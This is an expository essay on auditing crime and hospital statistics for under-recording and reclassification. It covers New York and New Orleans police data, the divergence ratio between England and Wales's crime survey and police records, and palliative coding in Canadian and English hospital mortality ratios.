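William Bratton, who was police commissioner when New York introduced CompStat, answered the survey of retired commanders by using homicide and car theft as anchor series. The Society Pages' *true crime numbers?* (2010) quotes his comparison of 1993 with 2009. Homicides fell from 1,951 to 471, or 76%, and car thefts fell 90%. Grand larceny, which is much easier to downgrade, fell only about 55%, although widespread downgrading should have made it fall the most.

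Outside records support both of Bratton's anchors. Zimring's *The City that Became Safe* (2011) compared police and health department counts of homicide over 19 years and found a correlation of .999 between their annual trends. Car theft fell 94% from 1990 to 2009 in police figures and just over 90% in the most complete insurance data. Zimring also used killings as an anchor for robbery. Deaths in robberies fell by more than non-fatal robberies, which fell 84%, so there is no sign that police were hiding non-fatal robberies. The victim survey also shows a marked fall in crime in the 1990s, according to Gotham Gazette (2004).

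This is strong evidence that crime in New York fell a great deal. But an auditor who compares only the percentage declines will not notice a gap between the two car-theft series. If both start at 100 in 1990, by 2009 the police series is at about 6 and the insurance series is between 9 and 10. Police were therefore counting at least a third fewer thefts in 2009 than they would have if the two series had moved together. The gap is small compared with the total fall, and a change in the share of drivers with theft insurance might explain it.

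The anchors also don't rule out downgrading of grand larceny. Suppose police correctly recorded 100 grand larcenies in 1993, then downgraded one in five in 2009 and published 45. The true number in 2009 would be about 56, a fall of 44% instead of 55%. Homicide and car theft would still have fallen further, so Bratton's argument would look just as good. The order of the declines may also have nothing to do with how police recorded the crimes, because different crimes respond to different things. Zimring estimated that changes in policing did far more to reduce car theft, robbery and burglary than to reduce larceny or assault.

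The trend in assault remains in dispute. According to Commonweal, serious assaults in the police figures fell 33% between 1995 and 2002. In a letter responding to a newspaper article, Eterno and Silverman (2010) cited other figures in which assaults with firearms more than doubled between 1999 and 2005. The two periods only partly overlap, and firearm assaults are only some of the serious assaults. Even so, a fall in homicide cannot show which series better reflects the trend in assault.

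### New Orleans and its missing assaults

In New Orleans, the homicide figures made the police's other numbers look suspicious. *Crime in New Orleans* (Wellford, Bond and Goodison, 2011) gives the city's 2009 homicide rate as 52 per 100,000 people, compared with 11 in cities of similar size. Yet the city's overall violent crime rate was slightly lower than theirs, at 777 against 805. Homicides therefore made up one in 15 violent crimes in New Orleans and one in 73 in the other cities.

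Wellford and colleagues treated the gap as real and concluded that the city's problem was homicide rather than crime in general, though they advised the police to have their data independently audited. *Times-Picayune/NOLA.com Report Suggests More Behind Crime Stat Gap* (Krall, 2013) reports that the mayor and police chief presented the gap as a good sign, while *Times-Picayune* reporters suspected that police had put crimes in the wrong categories. The criminologist Rick Rosenfeld, quoted in Police Magazine's *What's Really Going On With Crime Rates* (2013), saw two real possibilities, that residents were reporting fewer assaults or that police were classifying the reports differently.

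Homicide counts also depend on how often attacks kill, which varies with weapons and medical care. Attacks with guns are more likely to kill, and firearms accounted for about nine in ten of the 200 New Orleans homicides that Wellford and colleagues studied. Associated Press' *Deaths fall in New Orleans but not shootings* describes a later period in which the murder rate fell by more than 20% while shootings of all kinds fell only 5%. Some officials thought police had jailed the deadliest killers, but doctors pointed to faster surgery and better control of bleeding. An auditor relying on murders alone would have expected shootings to fall much more than they did.

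Two later audits supported the suspicion about classification but did not explain the assault gap. State auditors looked at 1,000 police calls from 2012 and judged that 319, including 186 serious incidents, should apparently have been in the crime statistics. According to Claims Journal (2013), the police chief objected that the sample was small and selective.

The New Orleans inspector general examined rape reports because the police figure was 43% below that of 24 other high-crime cities. Police had misclassified 41 of the 90 cases that auditors tested, according to the inspector general's *A Performance Audit of the New Orleans Police Department's Uniform Crime Reporting* (2014). They had put 20 in a miscellaneous category, marked 14 as unfounded and recorded 7 as sexual battery. The auditors chose cases by risk, so the 46% error rate does not apply to all rape reports. The police chief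 rejected the findings, and the inspector general said there was no evidence that the errors were intentional, according to the Associated Press (2014).

### How a series loses its independence

Two series can share a source even when different organisations publish them. Bratton considered car theft hard to downgrade because victims need a police report to claim on their insurance. But that requirement also means that if an officer refuses to take a report, the theft may be missing from both counts. Insurance claims are therefore more useful for detecting thefts that police relabelled after taking a report than thefts they never recorded.

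Emergency call records have a similar weakness if the system does not preserve the first entry. The New Orleans auditors could not sample from all calls that dispatchers first logged as rapes, because the dispatch system could not list calls by their original code. They had to sample from several categories instead, including unfounded and miscellaneous cases that had involved the rape squad.

The second recorder can also come under pressure. In a 2011 survey of members of the National Association of Medical Examiners, cited in the *Lancet* study, 22% of respondents said that an elected or appointed official had pressured them to change their finding on the cause or manner of a death. The survey did not measure how often they gave in, but the pressure is reason enough to ask who appoints the certifier and who can overrule them.

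Surveys become less reliable when fewer people answer, especially if victims drop out faster than others. If 500 people in a town of 10,000 are victims of crime each year, and 75% of both victims and non-victims respond, the survey correctly shows that 5% were victims. If response later falls to 50% among non-victims and 40% among victims, the survey shows about 4%, and crime appears to have dropped by a fifth. An auditor should therefore check the response rate for each year, and whether it fell most in the places or groups with the most crime.

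A survey or list can also end because a government cancels it or a newspaper moves on to other work. The data already collected remain useful only if another series covers some of the same years. The *Lancet* researchers could extend their comparison beyond The Counted's two years because the other press-based lists also covered those years, so they could measure how the lists differed. If a replacement starts only after the old series has stopped, an auditor cannot tell from the two series alone whether a jump between them comes from a change in the harm or in the method.

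## Measuring whether the two series drift apart

When two series overlap for many years, an auditor can check whether the gap between them changes. The usual measure is the *divergence ratio*, the publisher's count divided by the independent estimate. Both figures cover only the *comparable subset*, the part of the two series that covers the same kinds of events, people and period. For example, interviewers in England and Wales have asked households about crime since 1981, and the Office for National Statistics (ONS) compares their answers with police records.

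### Building the ratio

ONS's *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024) explains the calculation. Statisticians first choose offences that appear in both sources: violence with and without injury, robbery, theft from the person, domestic burglary, vehicle and bicycle theft, and criminal damage to homes and vehicles. They leave out fraud and computer misuse because victims report few cases (12% in the year to March 2024). The comparable categories cover more than three-quarters of the other offences that victims describe to interviewers.

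The definitions also have to match. The survey covers households, so the statisticians compare it with police-recorded robberies of personal property and leave out robberies of businesses. In April 2025, police had to start recording shop thefts involving violence or threats as robberies. Over the following year, recorded business robberies rose 91% and all recorded robberies rose 10%, although robberies of personal property fell 9%, according to The National's *Robbery, harassment and fraud rise across England and Wales* (2026). An auditor who compared all police-recorded robberies with the survey would have seen the ratio jump because of this change in definition.

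Next, the statisticians remove crimes that the police never heard about. Interviewers ask victims whether they reported each incident, as Police Foundation's *Crime is up* (2018) describes, and ONS keeps only incidents that the police came to know about in some way. Without this step the ratio would be low even if police recording were perfect, since only about 43% of comparable incidents reached the police in 2013–14. The ratio is then

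*R* = *P* / *S*

where *P* is the number of crimes in the subset that police recorded and *S* is the survey's estimate of the number that came to their attention.

In the year to March 2003, police recorded 3.2 million crimes in the subset and the survey estimate was 4.1 million, so the ratio of police to survey crimes was about 0.78. By the year to March 2024 the ratio was 1.63, because the survey estimate had fallen 65%, to 1.5 million, while the police count had fallen only about a quarter, to roughly 2.4 million.

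### Why the trend matters more than the level

In theory, a ratio of 1 means that police recorded every crime they heard about, but the police count and the survey never cover exactly the same crimes. The police count includes crimes against businesses and children under 16, which the adult survey does not cover and ONS cannot identify and remove. For example, companies keep about 16% of licensed vehicles. If they also suffer 16% of vehicle thefts, removing those thefts lowers the 2024 ratio for vehicle theft from 1.20 to 1.01.

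The ratio therefore depends on three things:

*R* = *q* × *b* / *s*

Here *q* is the share of reported crimes that police record, *b* is the factor by which victims outside the survey's reach increase the police count, and *s* is the share of police-known crimes against adults in households that the survey picks up. Suppose police record 80% of reported crimes, victims outside the survey's reach add 20% to the police count, and the survey picks up 80% of the crimes it should. The ratio is then 0.8 × 1.2 / 0.8, or 1.2, so police seem to record too much crime even though they leave out a fifth of reported crimes.

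If *b* and *s* stay the same, however, any change in the ratio comes from police recording. If the police start recording only 60% of reported crimes, the ratio will fall by a quarter, to 0.9, whether crime is rising or falling. An auditor can use the trend without knowing *b* or *s*, but has to ask whether either has changed.

The time periods also differ slightly. Respondents describe the 12 months before their interview, and interviews take place throughout the year, so the crimes in the survey happened on average about six months earlier than those in the police figures. If crime falls steadily by 10% a year, the ratio is about 5% too low every year, which creates no false trend. But a sudden change in crime distorts the ratio for a year or so. The survey for the year to March 2023 covered some months of COVID-19 restrictions that the police figures did not, and ONS suggests that this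 may explain why the gap was so large that year.

### Testing for a break or a slow drift

The police figure is a full count, so only the survey adds sampling error to the ratio. If the survey estimate has a margin of error *m*, expressed as a proportion of the estimate, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from *R*/(1 + *m*) to *R*/(1 − *m*). For violence in the year to March 2024, ONS gives a ratio of 2.64 and an interval from 2.06 to 3.68, which implies a margin of about 28%. The interval extends further above the ratio than below it because the survey estimate is in the denominator. Few respondents have been robbed, so the interval for robbery is much wider, from 1.22 to 4.53 around a ratio of 1.92.

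To compare two years, an auditor can take the natural logarithm of each ratio, so that a doubling and a halving count as equally large changes, and calculate

*z* = (ln *R*₂ − ln *R*₁) / √(*c*₁² + *c*₂²)

where *c* is the survey's relative standard error in each year, or *m*/1.96. If nothing but sampling error separates the two years, *z* will fall outside the range from −1.96 to 1.96 about once in 20 comparisons. With a margin of 28% in both years, the ratio has to rise by about 49%, or fall by about 33%, to pass this test.

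Francis and Walby (2025), in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime*, provide a series that can be used to test for drift. They matched the definitions of violence in the police records and the survey, and kept only the survey incidents that police knew about. The survey has no comparable figures for the two years most affected by the pandemic.

| Year to March | Violent crimes police recorded | Survey estimate known to police | Ratio |
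|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 576,000 | 872,000 | 0.66 |
| 2012 | 544,000 | 849,000 | 0.64 |
| 2013 | 527,000 | 824,000 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | 551,000 | 849,000 | 0.65 |
| 2015 | 664,000 | 927,000 | 0.72 |
| 2016 | 795,000 | 776,000 | 1.02 |
| 2017 | 897,000 | 620,000 | 1.45 |
| 2018 | 1,044,000 | 562,000 | 1.86 |
| 2019 | 1,159,000 | 577,000 | 2.01 |
| 2020 | 1,191,000 | 576,000 | 2.07 |
| 2023 | 1,293,000 | 408,000 | 3.17 |

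The largest single-year rise, 43% between 2015 and 2016, falls just short of the threshold if the survey's margin was the same as in 2024. Averaging several years gives a much clearer result. The mean ratio was 0.65 in the four years to 2014 and about three times as high, at 1.98, in the three years to 2020. Assuming the same margin, a rise of about 24% between those averages would have been enough to rule out chance.

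The auditor should choose the date of a suspected break from outside knowledge, such as the date of a new recording rule or an inspection. Trying every date will turn up false breaks, just as searching many categories turns up false destinations for reclassified cases.

A slow drift needs a different test, because no single year stands out. The auditor can fit a straight line to the logarithm of the ratio, and the slope is roughly the ratio's percentage change per year. If the survey's margin of error is 10% every year, a rise in one year has to exceed about 15% to be distinguished from chance, but a line through ten years of data can reveal a drift of little more than 1% a year. These tests allow only for sampling error, so a clear result could still come from a change in the survey or in the victims it leaves out.

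### The ratio falls, 2004 to 2013

Before 1998, police in England and Wales recorded only about 50% to 60% of the crimes that victims said had reached them, according to HMIC. A national recording standard took effect in April 2002, and the Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, audited forces' crime records between 2003 and 2007. By 2004 the ratio had risen above 0.9. (These figures come from an earlier version of the ONS series. ONS has since added attempted assaults to the survey side, which is one reason not to compare them directly with the 0.78 for 2003.)

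The ratio then fell by about 5% in the first five years of the new standard, as the police count fell 20% and the survey estimate 16%. Over the next five years it fell another 16%, as the police count fell 32% and the survey estimate 19%. By 2011–12 it was 0.71. The inspectors thought that the end of the Audit Commission's audits in 2007 had probably contributed, as police managers concentrated on performance targets.

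In January 2013 ONS published an analysis of the gap. Recorded crime had fallen twice as fast as similar crimes in the survey since 2006–07, according to the *Q&A* by the fact-checking organisation Full Fact. The falls were 33% and 17%, according to a copy of a BBC report kept by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news stories. Crime had fallen on both measures, so the police figures showed the right direction but probably exaggerated the fall.

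The statisticians offered several explanations. One was pressure from targets to downgrade incidents, according to a Guardian article copied by News Sniffer. John Flatley of ONS suggested that officers might be dealing with more minor crimes informally, and that budget cuts might have left less time for recording, as The Crime Prevention Website reported. LCCSA's *ACPO comment on Analysis of variation in crime trends* (2013) reprints a statement in which the Association of Chief Police Officers suggested that forces may have recorded crime over-zealously in the standard's early years. In that case, the falling ratio would partly reflect a return to normal. Too much recording at the start and too little at the end both make the ratio fall, so the ratio alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

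Parliament's Public Administration Select Committee took up the question later that year. In November 2013 serving and former officers told MPs that some forces routinely manipulated their crime figures, according to Full Fact's *Police crime figures not good enough for National Statistics quality mark* (2014). In January 2014 the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, withdrew the National Statistics designation from police recorded crime because of growing evidence that the data might be unreliable. In April the committee reported strong evidence that police were under-recording crime, particularly sexual offences, according to UK Parliament's *Why we can’t rely on police recorded crime statistics* (2014). The committee blamed targets for giving officers an incentive to misrecord.

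### What the 2014 audit found

The police inspectorate then did what a ratio cannot do and compared individual reports of crime with the records that forces had made of them. The auditors listened to calls and read incident logs from all 43 forces, using cases from the year to October 2013, before HMIC had announced the inspection. Its final report, in November 2014, separated three kinds of error:

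| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did police record the crime? | No, for 19% of reported crimes that they should have recorded |
| Did police have good reason to cancel the record? | No, for 664 of 3,246 sampled cancellations, or 20% |
| Did police put the crime in the right category? | Yes, for 96% of the records reviewed |

The falling ratio therefore reflected a real fault, but most of the missing crimes had never been recorded. An auditor who took the ratio as proof of downgrading would have been wrong about how most of them went missing.

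Wrongful cancellations were serious for the victims, including those in more than 200 rape cases, but had little effect on the national total. Police cancelled only 3.1% of the crimes they recorded. If a fifth of all cancellations were wrong, the wrongful ones removed about 0.6% of recorded crimes, far fewer than police had failed to record. The 0.6% is a rough estimate because the auditors examined cancellations only for rape, other violence and robbery.

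The share of unrecorded crimes was highest for violence (33%) and sexual offences (26%), and lower for burglary (11%). It also depended on how the report reached the police. Specialist staff who recorded crimes directly over the phone captured 98% of them. In separate case-management systems, which specialist units often used for child protection and similar work, the inspectors found 912 crimes that should have been recorded, of which police had recorded only 500. The national estimate of 19% excludes those systems, so the true rate was probably somewhat higher.

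The inspectors noted that their estimate, 81% recorded, matched the divergence ratio for 2013–14, also about 0.81. The match is encouraging but partly luck. Five of the audit's 12 months fell in the previous financial year, when the ratio was 0.71, and an average weighted by months is about 0.77. The audit also covered crimes against businesses and children, and offences outside the comparable subset, so a difference of a few points would not have been surprising.

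The audit also partly answers the police chiefs' argument. The inspectors found little over-recording, and by 2013 forces were plainly recording too few crimes. This evidence does not rule out over-recording ten years earlier, but it means a return to normal cannot fully explain the fall.

Motives were harder to establish. Inspectors attributed about half of the failures to record to poor supervision and about a fifth to ignorance of the rules. In more than a quarter, the police or the victim had disengaged, for instance by not returning calls. The inspectors wrote to 20 people who had given evidence to the parliamentary committee, and got no proof of manipulation from those who answered. They found an email in which an assistant chief constable told staff to investigate burglaries and robberies before recording them, because the numbers were too high. Among staff who recorded crimes and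 answered an online survey, about a fifth said they had felt pressure in the previous six months not to record a crime, but the respondents had chosen to take part and may not be typical.

The 96% figure does not rule out reclassification. In one case, attackers punched and kicked a young woman and took her trainers and house keys. An officer correctly recorded a robbery, but an investigator later changed it to an assault, reasoning that her shoes had probably fallen off. Robbery and assault both belong to the comparable subset, so a change like this does not affect the overall ratio. Separate ratios for each offence would help detect it, because the robbery ratio would fall and the violence ratio would rise. If police instead move a case outside the subset, for example by recording a theft as lost property, the overall ratio falls just as it does when they record nothing.

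### Why the ratio rose above 1

The ratio had already begun to recover in 2013–14, when the police count fell only 2% while the survey estimate fell 14%. ONS suggested that public attention to crime recording had improved compliance, and the inspectors agreed. From 2015 they visited forces unannounced, and they estimated that police recorded 67% of reported violent crimes in 2014 and 90% in 2021.

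Police figures later showed a 13% annual rise in crime. Bell (2017), in the ONS blog post *Crime*, called better recording the most important factor. The pattern across offences supports this view for the years up to 2019, because the two series follow similar trends once ONS removes violence, where recording improved most.

But better recording cannot explain the whole rise in the ratio. Overall, recording improved from about 81% to 92%, which raises the ratio by only about 15%. For violence, it improved from 67% to 90%, which raises the ratio by about 34%, but Francis and Walby's ratio more than tripled between 2014 and 2020. After accounting for this change in *q* in the formula above, a factor of about 2.4 remains for changes in *b*, changes in *s* and chance. Total recorded crime also rose by more than better recording can explain. It increased 57%, from 4.2 million in 2014–15 to 6.6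 million in the year to June 2025. ONS says that improvements in recording standards largely influenced this rise, as quoted in The Independent's *Crime in England and Wales*. But the measured gain in accuracy would produce only a quarter of it, so changes in the rules, in what people report or in crime itself must account for much of the rest.

A rule change in April 2015 enlarged *b* by requiring police to record a crime when a professional such as a doctor or social worker reports it, even if the victim has not confirmed it. ONS noted in 2017 that many of these victims live in care homes, which the survey does not cover, or may be unwilling to describe domestic abuse to an interviewer.

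The survey's weaknesses affect *s* and are greatest for violence. It leaves out children, although a separate survey covered those aged 10 to 15 until 2020. It also caps the number of incidents counted per victim so that a few extreme answers don't make the totals jump from year to year. For violence the cap is usually between 8 and 12, according to Francis and Walby, so someone attacked every week would usually add at most 12 incidents instead of 52. Many victims of domestic violence will not mention it to an interviewer. In the year to March 2023, about 491,000 people disclosed domestic abuse involving force when they typed their answers into a computer in private, compared with an estimate of 72,000 victims from the face-to-face questions.

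ONS calculated how far each weakness could explain the violence ratio of 2.64 in the year to March 2024.

| Adjustment to the violence ratio | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2.64 |
| Add children aged 10 to 15 to the survey estimate | 2.01 |
| Remove domestic violence from both series | 1.89 |
| Count every incident that repeat victims described | 1.44 |

Each result applies one adjustment to the original ratio. Multiplying the adjustments together would exaggerate their combined effect, because many repeat victims suffer domestic violence and would count twice.

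Removing the limit on repeat incidents is the largest adjustment and the least certain. It raises the estimate of all violent incidents from 1.1 million to 2.0 million, with a confidence interval from 1.1 million to 3.0 million. If the incidents that police knew about have a similar margin of error, the true ratio after this adjustment could be from about 1 to 2.6, and the upper end is almost the same as the unadjusted ratio.

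ONS gets a ratio of 0.51 for the year to March 2016 and 1.01 for the year to March 2020 when it combines all three adjustments, and concludes that the adjustments can fully explain why the unadjusted ratio is above 1. The adjustments probably overcorrect. The inspectors had found police recording 67% of violent crimes even before the improvements began, so it is hard to believe that police recorded only about half in 2016. The combined ratio also doubled in four years, while the measured recording rate rose by about a third over a longer period. The adjustments show that the survey's known gaps are large enough to matter, but they don't reliably measure the size of those gaps.

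### Did the survey always undercount violence?

Francis and Walby, a statistician and a sociologist, draw a stronger conclusion from the same gaps. They argue that the survey has always undercounted violence, and that poor police recording used to hide this by making the police count even lower. In their view, both counts behind the 2014 ratio of 0.65 were too low, and better police data have now exposed the survey's undercount.

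Francis and Walby doubt that children explain much of the gap. ONS added all the violent incidents that children described, but for adults it counts only those the police knew about. Most violence against children never reaches the police. When Francis and Walby applied the same restriction to children, they found that including children would add no more than 5% or 6% to the survey estimate in the years after 2014. On that basis, the 2024 ratio would fall only to about 2.5, not 2.01. Their correction makes the comparison more consistent, but it may be too small, because children may not know that a teacher or social worker has told the police, and the survey did not cover children under 10.

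The dispute over response rates matters more for the trend. About 73% of the households approached took part in the years before 2017–18, compared with 64% in 2019–20 and 42% in 2022–23. Between 2019–20 and 2022–23, police recorded 9% more violent crimes, while the survey's estimate of violent crimes that police knew about fell 29%. ONS maintains that the 2022–23 data were broadly similar in quality to the 2019–20 data. Francis and Walby object that ONS relied on research comparing people who answered at the first visit with people who answered after several, which provides no information about those who never answered. The response rate was lowest in London, at 32%. Francis and Walby think many of the people missing from the survey are poor or marginalised and more likely to be attacked.

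This is a good objection to ONS's evidence, but it does not show that non-response caused the fall. The pandemic also disrupted the comparison for 2022–23. A year later ONS's violence ratio was 2.64, lower than Francis and Walby's 3.17, although the two ratios use slightly different definitions and the difference is within sampling error.

Francis and Walby also find a conflict within the survey. Between 2013–14 and 2019–20, the face-to-face estimate of domestic violence incidents fell 60%, while the number of people who disclosed domestic abuse in private fell only 5%. But much of the contrast comes from comparing incidents with victims, since the face-to-face estimate of victims fell only 16%. The private questions also cover a wider range of abuse, including threats and stalking.

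Their estimate of the total is more speculative. They put the number of violent crimes in 2022–23 at about 5.2 million, more than five times the survey's 1.0 million. They scaled up most of the police count, assuming that police learn of 40.9% of violent crimes. Their total is higher partly because it includes stalking and harassment. With the survey's narrower definition, the same method gives 3.2 million. The 40.9% also comes from the survey, which they consider unrepresentative. If the people the survey misses are more likely to have had contact with the police, the true reporting rate is higher and both totals are too large.

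A constant undercount would not distort the survey's trend, just as steady misfiling barely changed Milwaukee's. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The quality of police recorded crime statistics for England and Wales* reports that ONS therefore still prefers the survey for trends in most violent crime, though ONS rates the evidence only "moderate". For robbery and theft from the person, ONS prefers police records because the survey finds too few victims to give stable figures. The choice for violence depends on whether the survey's shortfall has stayed constant, and the ratio between the survey and police counts cannot show whether it has. A third series can help, and ONS cites hospital emergency visits after assaults as partial support for the survey.

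## Looking for the missing cases in other categories

A divergence ratio can show that cases are missing from a headline count, but not where they went. If staff moved them to another category, that category should hold more cases than it otherwise would. The *compensation test* checks whether an unexplained rise in another category matches the shortfall in the headline category.

### What should rise, by how much and when

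If staff move *x* cases out of the headline category, its count ends up *x* below the true level, and the count for the category that receives them ends up *x* above. The extra cases should appear in the same hospitals or police precincts that lost headline cases, and at about the same time, unless they first spend some months under a "pending" label. They should also resemble headline cases. For example, if police file robberies as larcenies, the larceny files should include more injured victims.

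The destination count doesn't have to rise when cases are reclassified. Suppose an agency records 1,000 headline cases and 500 destination cases in one year. The next year, both kinds of harm fall by a fifth, and staff move 80 cases from the headline category to the destination category. The destination count still falls, from 500 to 480.

| | Headline cases | Destination cases | Destination cases per headline case |
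|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 1,000 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Year two, with correct recording | 800 | 400 | 0.50 |
| Year two, after staff move 80 cases | 720 | 480 | 0.67 |

The ratio of the destination count to the source count rises by a third, even though the destination count falls by 4%. Someone watching only the destination count would conclude that no cases had moved there. Each moved case raises the ratio's numerator and lowers its denominator, while anything that changes both counts in the same proportion, such as population growth, cancels out. Even where the destination is large, as in the earlier example of 2,000 serious and 8,000 minor cases, the ratio rises 14% when the destination count rises only 2.5%.

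To turn the ratio into a number of cases, the auditor needs to know what it should have been. If *H* is the published headline count, *D* the published destination count and *r* the ratio that correct recording would have produced, then

*x* = (*D* − *rH*) / (1 + *r*)

In the example, this gives (480 − 0.5 × 720) / 1.5, or 80. *r* is hard to estimate because last year's ratio works only if nothing else has changed the mix of cases, and something often has. New York's lost-property reports, for example, may have risen because people had more mobile phones to lose. An auditor therefore needs to base the expected size of the destination category on something other than the two counts, such as the ratio at similar institutions or a prediction from the characteristics of the cases.

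The test cannot detect cases that were never recorded, because they do not increase the count in any other category. It can also miss cases that staff spread across several other categories, unless the auditor adds the counts for those categories together.

### How a code lowers a hospital's death rate

Hospital mortality ratios are a good subject for the test because the destination is a single code, and researchers have records of millions of patients. A raw death rate would be unfair to hospitals with older and sicker patients, so analysts compare the deaths that occurred with the number they would expect. London Review of Books' *Rigging the death rate* gives the formula for the most widely used measure, the hospital standardised mortality ratio (HSMR):

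HSMR = 100 × observed deaths / expected deaths

Observed deaths are those that occurred in the hospital. To calculate expected deaths, analysts use national data on patients with the same diagnosis, age, sex and type of admission to estimate each patient's risk of dying, and then add up the risks. Ten patients with a 20% risk each contribute two expected deaths. A ratio of 100 means a hospital had as many deaths as expected, and a higher ratio means it had more.

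Some patients come to hospital to die. Coders use the diagnosis code Z51.5 for patients who receive palliative care, which aims to relieve symptoms rather than cure. Canada's national measure excludes patients for whom this is the main diagnosis. The English version, produced by Dr Foster Intelligence, kept such patients but assigned them a higher risk of death. Under either method, a hospital's ratio falls if it applies the code to more of the patients who die.

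For example, a hospital might have 1,000 observed and 1,000 expected deaths. Its coders might then add the palliative code to the records of 100 patients who died, whose predicted risk of death averaged 30%.

| Treatment of the 100 patients | Observed deaths | Expected deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No palliative code | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Analysts exclude them | 900 | 970 | 93 |
| Analysts raise their predicted risk to 80% | 1,000 | 1,050 | 95 |

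Excluding a death lowers the ratio because it removes one death from the observed total but only 0.3 from the expected total. If coders also apply the code to patients who survive, excluding those patients removes expected deaths but no observed ones, which pushes the ratio back up. A hospital therefore lowers its ratio most when it looks for palliative care only in the records of patients who died.

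The effect can be much larger than in this example. Downar, Sibbald and Lazar describe a hospital in Winnipeg, Canada, that looks dangerous, with a ratio of 118, if the calculation includes palliative patients, but exceptionally safe, with a ratio of 55, if it leaves them out.

An auditor should plot the ratio's two parts, observed and expected deaths, separately before looking for moved cases. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, did this for an English hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more public hospitals) whose ratio had risen from 99 to 118 in a year. Observed deaths had stayed stable, so the rise came from a fall in expected deaths. Better coding can also lower the ratio without any fall in observed deaths.

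### Canada after publication

The Canadian Institute for Health Information announced in 2007 that it would publish the standardised mortality ratios of large hospitals, and did so that November. The national ratio then fell, and officials credited publication. Chong, Nguyen and Wilcox tested this claim in *Trends in Canadian hospital standardised mortality ratios and palliative care coding 2004–2010*, using 12.6 million discharges from 606 hospitals outside Quebec.

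They needed to estimate how much palliative coding to expect, since Canadian patients were getting older and sicker and some increase was natural. Using data from 2004 to 2005, they built a model that predicted how many patients would have palliative care as their main diagnosis. It used each patient's age, length of stay and number of procedures, whether the patient had metastatic cancer, and whether the case was medical or surgical. They then divided the actual number of patients with the code by the predicted number and multiplied by 100, which is how the mortality ratio is calculated for deaths.

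Between 2004–2006 and 2008–2010, the mortality ratio fell by 8.55 points and the palliative ratio rose by 48.83 points, so hospitals were coding about 50% more palliative patients than the model predicted from their mix of patients. The two monthly series had a correlation of −0.86, but this adds little evidence because any two series with steady trends in opposite directions will correlate strongly.

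A rise in the destination category does not by itself show how much of the headline fall it explains, so Chong and colleagues recalculated the mortality ratio with the palliative patients included. The usual model could not assign a risk of death to the many palliative patients who had no other diagnosis on record. The researchers instead tried the lowest and highest risks that the model gave to any other diagnosis, then a risk based on death rates in palliative units, and finally a new version of the model that treated palliative care as another diagnosis. They also ran the model without any main diagnoses.

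Under these scenarios, the change in the mortality ratio ranged from a fall of 6.35 points to a rise of 2.30. Palliative coding accounts for about a quarter of the published improvement in the first case and all of it in the second. Chong and colleagues thought mortality had probably still fallen, but more slowly than the published figures implied. They also warned that the recalculated ratios are not strictly comparable with the published one, so "at least a quarter" is a rough estimate.

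The change was much larger at some hospitals than others. In the last year of the study, 6 of 84 large hospitals had ratios at least 10 points worse when the calculation included palliative patients. Their average palliative ratio was 347, compared with 140 at the others. An auditor would start with those six hospitals' files.

The timing does not establish why hospitals used the code more. The institute had issued new guidelines on palliative coding in 2006, only a year before it announced publication, and hospitals that simply followed them would also have used the code more. Some hospitals may also have offered more palliative care. The researchers doubted that this could explain the whole increase, but they had no data on how much palliative care hospitals provided.

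### The West Midlands surge

England had a similar rise in palliative coding. Hospital deaths among patients with the code rose from under 400 a month in 2004 to 1,800 a month by 2009, according to Straight Statistics' *The coding maze*. At Medway, a trust in south-east England, the share of deaths with the code rose from zero to 40% in three months, after a consultancy told the trust that it was underusing the code.

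The most disputed case involved Mid Staffordshire, a West Midlands trust that became notorious for neglecting patients. In April 2007 Dr Foster published the trust's mortality ratio, which at 127 was the fourth worst in the country. In March 2008 the health regulator announced an investigation. The share of the trust's deaths with a palliative code rose from zero in the last quarter of 2007 to 34% in the third quarter of 2008, and its ratio fell below 100 for the first time since 1997.

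Brian Jarman, the Imperial College professor who had developed the ratio, told a public inquiry that two neighbouring trusts had made the same change at the same time. HSJ, a magazine for health service managers, reported that by the third quarter of 2008 the figure was almost 40% at George Eliot and 78% at Walsall. Jarman said that for changes of this size to be real, all three trusts would have had to become "terminal care hospitals overnight". He suspected a concerted effort to remove deaths from their records.

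The trusts had another explanation. In 2007 the national coding rules changed to cover patients with incurable conditions who were not necessarily about to die. Mid Staffordshire acknowledged that its coding changed about a year after the rules did, but said trusts across the country made a similar change later. Walsall said it had found it was using the code too rarely and told staff to correct this, but that coders misread the instruction and applied the code to patients who should not have had it.

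Across English hospitals, the share of deaths with a palliative code rose from 5% in 2007–08 to 7.8% in 2008–09, and had reached 11.3% by the spring of 2009. Mid Staffordshire's starting point of zero was therefore almost certainly too low, and some of its rise was a proper correction. But if it had only caught up with the 2008–09 average, its share would have stopped at about 8% instead of 34%. The rule change explains why the share rose, but it accounts for perhaps a quarter of the increase. It also does not explain why the West Midlands trusts changed their coding a year after the rules changed, in the same months as the investigation.

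Even so, the palliative code was not the only reason their ratios improved. Straight Statistics reported that Walsall's medical director attributed a third of his trust's improvement to it. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* (Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues, 2013) used an index that does not include palliative codes, and on that index Mid Staffordshire still improved faster than any other general trust in England. Care may have improved after the investigation, or the trust may have changed other codes.

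There is some evidence that the Mid Staffordshire trust did change other codes. Hawkes (2010), in *Patient coding and the ratings game*, noticed that its published death rate after a broken hip was 19.87, on a scale where the national average was 100. When he asked about the figure, the trust confirmed it and credited better coding. Elderly patients with a broken hip often develop pneumonia in hospital. If coders then record pneumonia as the main diagnosis, a death counts towards the pneumonia figures and the hip-fracture death rate falls. The trust's coding manager told the inquiry that the rules required this when the later illness had become the main condition. An auditor can test this explanation by checking whether deaths under pneumonia and similar diagnoses rose as hip-fracture deaths fell.

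The inquiry found no evidence that Mid Staffordshire had deliberately rigged its ratio, according to the London Review of Books. The compensation test had detected an abnormal movement of cases but could not show what the coders intended.

### An index that ignores the code

England's health service responded by changing the measure. *Report from the Steering Group for the National Review* (2010), by the Steering Group for the National Review of the Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio, proposed a new index, the Summary Hospital-level Mortality Indicator (SHMI). The SHMI counts deaths up to 30 days after discharge, so a hospital cannot improve its figure by sending dying patients home. It also makes no adjustment for palliative care, so using the palliative care code does not improve the figure either.

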